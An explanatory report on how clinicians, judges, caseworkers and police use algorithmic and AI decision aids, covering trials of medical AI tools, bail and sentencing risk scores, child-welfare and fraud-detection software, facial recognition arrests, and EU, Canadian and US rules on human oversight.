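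The physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits that ended with a green result for diagnosis, compared with 46.2% of those that ended with a red one. The colours were therefore informative, but a clinician who took green to mean "correct" would often have been wrong.

Management also had to encourage clinicians to act on the tool's warnings. In the first month, the share of visits with an unresolved red warning was about the same whether or not clinicians could see the warnings, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Penda then made the software faster, appointed colleagues to coach others, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with everyone else's. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

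### Better records without a clear change in health

In Korom and colleagues' study, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the AI tool said eight days later that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

A larger test of patient outcomes followed in 2026. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%).

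After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the result because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. If patients at clinics like this were sicker, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the trial doesn't rule out the possibility that the tool has no benefit.

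The records improved again. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. The odds of approval were about 1.7 times as high for each. But the tool made no clear difference to several decisions, including antibiotics for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering", according to NIHR Birmingham BRC.

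The effect may have been small partly because clinicians were reluctant to follow the tool. The experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these responses unjustified. Since so few warnings were rated unsafe or inappropriate, very few of the unjustified responses can have come from following bad advice, and most were probably underreliance. Clinicians received no extra incentives to use the tool, unlike in the earlier study.

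The measure of success may also miss some of the benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her find an abnormal sound in an infant's heart. She says on any other day she would have missed it and the child would have gone home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. An infant with a missed defect could seem well for 14 days, so a trial like this one might record no treatment failure. Deaths and hospital stays would be more convincing measures, but only 31 of the trial's patients had either. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

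### Faster answers and unused software

Software can have official approval without making doctors more accurate. Prof. Valmed is a language model system with the European CE mark for medical use. In the ALLIANCE trial, 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three cases of rare disease, first unaided and then with either Prof. Valmed or their usual sources. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), both groups improved by almost the same amount. The cases were written descriptions from published reports, so the trial didn't test the system on real patients.

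| | Prof. Valmed | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first choice before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first choice after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). The researchers found signs of substantial overreliance, though the matching accuracy doesn't prove that physicians copied the system's answers. Physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% with the system, far above their accuracy. Saving nearly two minutes is valuable if accuracy stays the same, but less so if greater confidence leads doctors to stop looking for other explanations. Only about a quarter of the participants were rheumatologists, and three difficult cases can't show how the system would perform on common complaints.

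Doctors may also stop using a tool that works. SHAKED, a system built on several language models, offered suggestions to doctors in one unit of an emergency department while a parallel unit worked without it. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that experts found 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks. Patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours.

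Use also fell during each shift, with the odds that a doctor would open the software dropping by 28% every hour. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but crowding or a different mix of tasks late in a shift could have the same effect. Fatigue within shifts doesn't explain the decline from week to week, unless doctors were more tired by the fourth week. Some may have tried the software and decided that they didn't need it for most patients. Doctors were much more willing to use it for radiology consultations.

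This is a particular problem for written guidance. When the software runs automatically, as it did at Penda, doctors don't have to open it, but they still have to read the guidance.

### How rarely studies measure patients' health

Many studies of clinical AI can't show an effect on patients because nobody used the software in their care. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, covered 20 studies, only eight of which tested a tool in live or prospective settings. Most of the 20 were single-centre studies. Some tools performed worse in prospective multi-site tests than on old records but still reduced deaths among high-risk patients.

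Even studies in real clinics often measure something other than patients' health. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, includes 15 studies of prediction and decision support. One measured how long therapists spent on administration, and another measured how long it took to plan radiotherapy. In a study of 20,506 patients, automatic prompts raised the share who had a recorded conversation about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%. Such conversations may help patients, but this figure doesn't measure whether they did.

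One of the 15 studies measured deaths. Among 6,848 US patients with pneumonia, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with AI support. The review suggests that tools work better when hospitals build them into staff's existing routines than when the tools only send alerts. Such integration probably helps, but AI Consult was part of Penda's record system and still didn't clearly improve patients' health.

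### Trials of whole systems

Most trials measure the effect of the whole system, including its alerts, its training sessions and the changes to people's work, which is what a hospital buying software needs to know. They provide much less evidence on whether guidance is better than a recommendation, because the groups differ in several ways at once.

| System | Form of help | When clinicians see it | What else differed between the groups |
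|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish screening AI | Sorting, with marks on scans | Risk score assigned before reading | A single radiologist read some scans |
| Vara MG | Recommendations | "Normal" tag before reading, alert afterwards | The viewing software, which radiologists chose for each scan |
| AI Consult (2025 study) | Recommendations with reasons | After the clinician completes each part of the record | Coaching and personal feedback on unresolved warnings |
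| Prof. Valmed | Suggested diagnoses | After the physician's first answer | Usual sources in the other group |
| SHAKED | Suggestions on request | When the doctor opens it | The emergency unit |

In Sweden, the AI's marks might have revealed cancers that radiologists would have overlooked. Radiologists might also have looked harder at scans they knew were high-risk, or been less tired because they read fewer scans. Each explanation would justify a different product, so if most of the improvement came from sorting the scans by risk, for instance, a hospital could use the scores and leave out the marks.

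None of these trials compared showing doctors arguments for and against a finding with showing them a named answer. To isolate the effect of guidance, researchers would need to give two groups of doctors the same model, at the same moment and with the same training, and change only what appears on the screen. AI Consult would suit such a trial because Penda could hide the suggested action from half of its clinicians and still show them the reasons.

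### Loss of skill

Doctors who work with AI every day might get worse at working without it. Agweyu and colleagues raise this worry and cite a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI, before and after clinics introduced it. Doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients afterwards.

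This result is consistent with a loss of skill, but other changes between the two periods could also explain it. Suppose doctors find growths in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk ones. If the share of high-risk patients falls from a half to a quarter, the overall rate drops from 30% to 25%, even though the doctors are as good as before. A heavier workload could also lower detection. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they record, such as age.

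A comparison with clinics that never adopted AI would have helped, because a similar fall there would point to another cause. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors might not have lost skill. A doctor used to seeing the AI's marks may look less carefully when they are missing, and might recover after a few weeks without them. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have both groups examine similar patients without it.

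Penda's records suggest the opposite. At the start of the 2025 study, 45% of visits by clinicians with AI Consult triggered a red warning on the first check of some part of the record. By the end, this had fallen to 35%. The software also checked records from clinicians without AI Consult but did not show them the results, and their rate stayed between 45% and 50%. Both groups worked during the same months, so a change in season or patients is unlikely to explain the difference.

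The clinicians with the tool had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before it pointed them out. This may be because AI Consult comments on work the clinician has already done, while marks in a colonoscopy appear during the search and can replace part of it. But the clinicians may also have learned to write what the software looks for. They also still had the tool when the study ended, so Penda could find out whether the improvement lasts by hiding the warnings from some of them while the software continues to record those warnings.

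## Evidence from courts, public agencies and police

A court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns what that person would have done if released, whereas a hospital can often find out later whether a patient had cancer. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe. If a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and ten of them commit new crimes, those ten releases look like mistakes. But nobody can calculate the judge's accuracy without knowing how many of the 40 jailed defendants would have committed no new crimes.

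### A randomised trial of bail scores

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners decide soon after an arrest whether to release a defendant on a signature bond, which requires no money, or demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date and a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula turns these scores into a recommendation, which commissioners don't have to follow, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

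From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave commissioners the PSA in a random half of hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls this the first real-world field experiment of its kind. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They had the PSA's recommendation for every case, including those where the commissioner didn't see it.

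| Commissioner's decision | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as the PSA recommended | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail, as the PSA recommended | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Signature bond, against the PSA | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, against the PSA | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the PSA raised commissioners' agreement with its recommendation from about 70% to 76% of cases. When they still departed from it, they were usually more lenient.

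### Comparing decisions when some outcomes are hidden

Random assignment makes it possible to compare commissioners' decisions with and without the PSA, even though some outcomes are hidden. The two groups of defendants should contain about the same share of people who would commit a new crime if released. Suppose each group has 100 defendants. Without the PSA, commissioners release 60, and 50 of them commit no new crime. With it, they release 62, and 53 of them commit no new crime.

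Both groups contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble, so three fewer of them faced needless bail with the PSA. The number of people who were released and committed crimes also fell, from ten to nine. The PSA therefore prevented four errors per 100 cases, although the total number of errors in each group is unknown.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to the real cases and found that the PSA made no significant difference to commissioners' errors, whether the outcome measured was new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

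Judging the PSA alone is harder because it never decided a case by itself. It would have changed the result only where its recommendation differed from the commissioner's decision. In the 943 cases where commissioners didn't see the PSA, they released 195 people for whom it recommended bail, and the outcomes of those releases are known. They also demanded bail from 89 people for whom it recommended release, and it is unknown what those people would have done if released without bail.

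About a quarter of all the defendants committed a new crime. If that was also true of the 195, bail would have been right for 49 of them and needless for 146, so following the PSA would have added a net 97 errors. The other 89 cases could raise or lower that total by up to 89, so the PSA alone would make between 8 and 186 more errors than the commissioners.

The actual method narrows this range by also using the half of the trial in which commissioners saw the PSA. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have led to needless bail significantly more often than the commissioners' decisions did. They found no clear difference between the two in how many people would be released and then commit crimes.

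Whether that makes the commissioners better depends on how bad each error is. The data clearly favour them only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Someone who thinks the new crime is worse can't conclude from this trial that either did better. For violent crime, the threshold falls to 0.35. Only 5% of defendants had a new violent offence, so most cash bail was needless by that measure.

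Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model, to decide the same cases from the information that the PSA uses. It required bail needlessly far more often than commissioners did. But the researchers prompted it to require bail when the risks were "too high" without defining this, so the needless bail may have come from a low evidence threshold rather than poor judgment of risk. No commissioner saw its answers, so the test doesn't show how well judges would decide with a language model's help. Llama 3 is also much weaker than today's models.

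### Why changed decisions didn't change outcomes

The trial's final results are in Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The PSA moved commissioners' decisions towards its recommendations, particularly for some high-risk defendants. These are the decisions for people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime:

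| Decision | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

Yet 28% of all defendants committed a new crime when commissioners had the PSA, compared with 27% when they didn't. The PSA also made no significant difference to violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court weren't much more likely to miss it than those with low scores. The other is that bail rarely changes what people do. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

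If that estimate is right, even excellent advice could have prevented little crime. Among 100 people with a score of 5, the PSA led commissioners to demand bail from 13 more. If bail deterred 5% of those 13 from offending, it would prevent less than one offence. A trial can therefore show no effect on crime because the advice was bad, because commissioners used it badly, or because crime would have been similar whichever decision they made.

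This also exposes a weakness in the earlier comparison of errors, which counts bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime if released without it, even if bail would not have stopped them. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose judging decisions by what would happen under each option. They distinguish four groups: people who would not offend either way, people who would offend only without bail, people who would offend either way, and people who would offend only with bail. A risk score can't separate these groups because it predicts only what happens without bail.

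Imai and colleagues tested the approach on 9,855 first arrests from a trial of the PSA in Utah. The judges decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files. Because the judges did not see defendants or hear lawyers argue, the researchers could more plausibly estimate what would have happened under a different decision.

The disagreements ran in the opposite direction from those in Dane County. Utah judges demanded cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7% of cases when they didn't see it and 46.1% when they did. They released people against its recommendation in about 5% of cases. The more heavily the researchers counted bail itself as a harm, the more often their analysis favoured decisions made with the PSA.

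The PSA's scores work the same way everywhere, but each place chooses its own formula for turning them into recommendations. A county that worries more about needless detention could recommend release at a score where another county recommends bail. Giving judges only the scores would leave more of this choice to them. Neither trial tested that, because judges saw the scores and the recommendation together.

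### How Virginia judges used their discretion

Virginia has used risk scores in sentencing since the early 2000s. According to *Judging Risk*, it was the first state to include them in its sentencing guidelines so that the lowest-risk drug and property offenders could receive alternative sentences. The scores are advisory, and Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders the tool recommended for diversion from prison or jail.

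The recommendations still influenced sentences. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders whose scores fell just below the cutoff for diversion with those just above it. The two groups had almost the same risk, so a sudden difference in their sentences at the cutoff probably came from the recommendation. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

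Judges mostly punished people with low scores less and people with high scores more. The overall use of prison and jail for nonviolent offenders didn't change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason is that judges were lenient towards young offenders. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the risk score, but courts have long treated young people as less to blame. The table shows how the tool changed young offenders' sentences relative to those of older offenders, and how it would have changed them if judges had always followed it.

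| | Chance of prison or jail | Length of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change | 4 points higher | 12% longer |
| If judges had always followed the tool | 15 points higher | 53% longer |

A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence is undeserved, so not all of this leniency is a failure to use good advice. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also concludes that judges' departures from the recommendations were systematic and suggest the judges had other aims.

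Judges could also use this discretion unfairly. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, racial disparities in sentencing grew after Virginia adopted it. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that disparities changed, but they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences.

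Virginia designed its separate tool for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for people with high scores. Offenders just above the cutoff did get sentences 34% longer than those just below, but sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may protect a judge from political attack if someone they treated leniently commits another crime. This is the reverse of McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which fear of blame makes a judge harsher.

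### Loomis and the limits on risk scores

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) set limits on how judges may use risk scores in sentencing. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and using a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tool when ruling out probation. The sentences totaled 11 years, including six in confinement.

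Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process. The company that made COMPAS kept the formula secret, so he couldn't check whether his score was accurate. The score also described groups of similar people instead of him as an individual, and it took gender into account. The court upheld the sentence but distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable uses of the scores.

| A judge may consider the score when | A judge may not use the score |
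|---|---|
| Diverting a low-risk offender from prison | To decide whether someone goes to prison |
| Assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision | As the deciding factor in that assessment |
| Setting the conditions of probation or supervision | To decide how severe a sentence should be |

Judges must also explain which other factors support their decision. Any report that gives them a COMPAS score must include warnings that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it may overrate the risk posed by minority offenders, and that such tools need regular monitoring and updating.

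These limits are hard to enforce. A judge who decides that someone can't live safely in the community will usually send them to prison, so a score that judges are allowed to use for the first decision will often affect the second. The trial judge in Loomis's case said the score only confirmed other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. That may be true, but nobody can test it in a single case. Virginia's results show that a recommendation can shift sentences on average even though judges are free to ignore it.

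The warnings have a similar weakness, because a judge who reads that the formula is secret has a reason to be cautious but doesn't learn whether a particular defendant's score is too high. The Wisconsin Supreme Court expected judges to disregard scores that conflict with other evidence. It also quoted a prediction from official guidance that corrections staff would disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, but that figure alone can't show whether staff overrule the right scores.

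### When staff saw the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test whether staff could tell when a score was wrong. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will be reported again or removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

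For some time, a fault gave the tool wrong values for some of its inputs, often zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
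| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that was wrong | 57% |

Workers often recognised a serious case even when its score was too low. Cases that should have had a mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw. The later investigations also support the workers' judgement. In the 11 to 15 range, the county opened a case for services after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

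Their decisions changed when the tool arrived, so they weren't simply ignoring it. Before then, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for a mandatory label, compared with 71% afterwards. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at around 45%, so they were choosing different cases.

Workers did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 57% of the families wrongly given the mandatory label, only nine percentage points below the rate for all families with the label. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close those cases, but not to investigate a family with a low score. That requirement probably made these errors harder to correct, and a needless investigation can harm a family.

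The comparison has other limits. The corrected score is a better prediction, but it can still be wrong about a child. Most of the wrong scores were close to the corrected ones, and the fault didn't affect families at random. But this is unusually good evidence, because an experimenter could not ethically show child welfare staff false scores about real children.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. Workers could hear the report and look up the original records, where the missing information was still correct, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who start work with the tool might not develop the same skill. The first condition is a strong argument against hiding the original records, as MedGellan did.

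The tool didn't show workers the inputs behind its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying them might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from checking the original records. Workers could treat the displayed inputs as guidance too, and believe a false zero among them.

### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the tool had worsened racial disparities. After it was introduced, the share of reports that workers investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Workers' willingness to investigate high-risk cases also didn't seem to depend on how poor the family's neighbourhood was.

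Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, later estimated that if the county had followed the score alone, the shares of Black and white children investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

These findings are compatible, because one compares the county before and after the tool and the other compares its workers with a hypothetical automated system. The county never based decisions on the score alone, so the 20-point figure depends on the rule that the researchers assumed. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that workers chose the right cases. Still, automating this decision could have widened a disparity that human judgement was reducing. In Virginia's most responsive courts, human judgement increased a disparity, so keeping a person in charge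 doesn't have a predictable effect on fairness.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that looked for signs of fraud in benefit claims. It decided many cases without any employee reviewing them. For instance, it could find people guilty of fraud when they failed to answer an online questionnaire in time. They then faced demands for repayment and heavy penalties.

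The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years:

| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That is roughly 34,000 false findings by the software alone and another 10,000 in which an employee played some part. The lower error rate in cases involving employees suggests that they caught some mistakes, but the agency didn't assign cases to them at random. Employees may have handled cases in which the claimant had replied and the facts were clearer. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a brief look at one document.

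Even the lower rate was terrible, with false findings in more than four out of ten cases that involved employees. A person's involvement was therefore not enough to make automated accusations safe. Allegheny County's workers had records they could check and experience of deciding without the tool. An employee who sees mainly the software's reason for suspicion is much less able to correct its mistakes.

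The Michigan case also shows why a right of appeal may not be enough. The agency put some notices in online accounts that people no longer used, so those people could miss the deadline to contest an accusation they had never seen.

### Investigative leads that end in arrest

Facial recognition software compares a picture, such as a still from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Police departments commonly call the result an investigative lead, which in principle means officers must find other evidence before they arrest anyone.

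Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry image of the thief to Williams's old driving licence photograph. The match report carried a warning that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detectives then put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft. The contractor picked Williams, and police held him for about 30 hours.

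A line-up can repeat a mistake made by facial recognition software, so it may not be separate evidence. The software searches a huge number of faces for the one most like the picture of the thief. Even if the person it finds is innocent, they will probably resemble the thief, so a witness may well choose them.

Suppose a match has a 30% chance of being right, and a witness would pick the real thief from a line-up 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent person 10% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by eight, raising the probability from 30% to 77%. But if the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 70% of the time, the probability rises only to 33%. An officer who treats the lookalike as an ordinary suspect counts the same information twice, which is the mistake Amin and colleagues modelled.

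A crime victim can also wrongly confirm a facial recognition match. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a robbery and carjacking. Facial recognition had produced her name, and the victim then picked her photograph from a line-up. Prosecutors dropped the case.

In June 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit brought by Williams. Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. Before putting a person identified by a match in a photo line-up, they must have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city agreed to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

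The line-up rule is the most important of these. Officers following the old label had to find more evidence but could do so in a way that was bound to favour the match. The new rule specifies what kind of evidence counts and requires it before the match can influence a witness.

In January 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without other evidence connecting them to the crime. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams on a charge of indecent exposure after running a facial recognition search and having a witness identify him from photographs. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

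Facial recognition matches don't qualify as guidance, because they identify a suspect by name. An officer can copy the name into a warrant application without examining any other evidence. Calling the match a lead changes what the officer is supposed to do next, but the officer still has the name. Softer wording did reduce the AI's influence in the crisis hotline experiment, but participants there still had to decide whom to send. An officer with a facial recognition match already has a named suspect and is under pressure to solve the case.

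Software could come closer to guiding officers by pointing out which features of two faces match and which differ, or by warning that an image is too blurred to compare. Officers might ignore this too, as they seem to have ignored the difference in height in New York, which was available without any software.

These cases show that a warning label and a human decision don't reliably prevent wrongful arrests, but not how often such arrests happen. Most departments don't publish the number of facial recognition searches or the arrests based on them. Ten known wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,000 such arrests but 0.01% of 100,000. The count of known cases is also incomplete, because a defendant may never learn that police used the software, and an innocent person may plead guilty to get out of jail.

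The cases also cannot show whether facial recognition leads to more wrongful arrests than the methods it replaces, since witnesses misidentified people long before it existed. To find out, researchers would need records of every search, including unsuccessful ones, and of the other evidence police had before each arrest. Detroit's audit covers only searches that led to a warrant, but it could still show how often officers relied on the match alone.

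## Legal responsibility and public blame

Detroit's settlement on facial recognition specified what evidence officers need before they act on a match. Most laws on AI-assisted decisions are less specific. They require a person to take part, understand the software's output or be able to overrule it, but they rarely require anyone to check whether that person prevents errors.

### When a score counts as the decision

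Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a loan. It does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

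The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because an organisation could have an employee approve everything the software decides. European data protection authorities tried to close it with guidelines that require meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some companies that only supply scores. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit-rating company. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the bank had made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans when the score was too low.

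The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, the applicant would have had no one to turn to for an explanation of the score. The bank that made the lending decision didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced it, would have had no duty to explain it because it hadn't made a decision.

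The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that buys a score to rank referrals, if its staff nearly always refuse appointments to low-scoring patients. Labelling the score "for information only" wouldn't settle the matter, because the test depends on what staff do with it. Arguments for and against a diagnosis are less likely to count as a decision, since they don't determine what the reader will do.

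Courts will need a way to tell when people draw strongly on a score, and how often they agree with it is a poor measure. In Dane County, for example, commissioners' decisions matched most bail recommendations even when the commissioners hadn't seen them. An organisation that wants to show that its staff decide for themselves should compare their decisions with and without the score.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

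Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include credit scoring, emergency triage and some work by police and courts. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret, reject or reverse its output, and stop the system. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

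Under the article, overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, especially one that provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Because the article covers information as well as recommendations, a developer can't avoid this requirement by having software write arguments instead of answers.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy on its own, because a doctor who knows about it still can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. In the heart-sound trial, a general reminder that people trust machines too much might not have shown participants that their AI had broken down.

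The Act has stricter rules for identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt police where they consider this disproportionate. Two officers could still make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred picture with the same lookalike.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act to delay its rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so developers still have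 no official standard for effective oversight.

AI-enabled medical devices remain subject to the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. But the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds a power to limit some requirements, including those on human oversight in Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until August 2027 to specify which requirements and systems this affects, so makers of AI that reads X-rays don't yet know whether Article 14 will apply to them in full.

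### Canada's four levels of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels, based on how serious and reversible the effects of the system's decisions are. The system can decide without a person at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

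The directive sensibly limits the cost of human review by having a person check decisions that would be hard to undo and letting software handle the rest. But each department completes its own questionnaire and may have an incentive to arrive at a low level. At the higher levels, an official can approve every recommendation without reading the file and still formally make the final decision. The directive also doesn't cover provincial hospitals or city police.

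### What American doctors must be able to review

In the United States, a person's involvement can determine whether software needs official clearance at all. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
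- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

The agency's treatment of single recommendations changed in January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The new version still treats a specific output as failing the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the conditions in every other way, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules. These are some of its examples:

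| FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules | FDA still does |
|---|---|
| Recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a summary with a specific diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |

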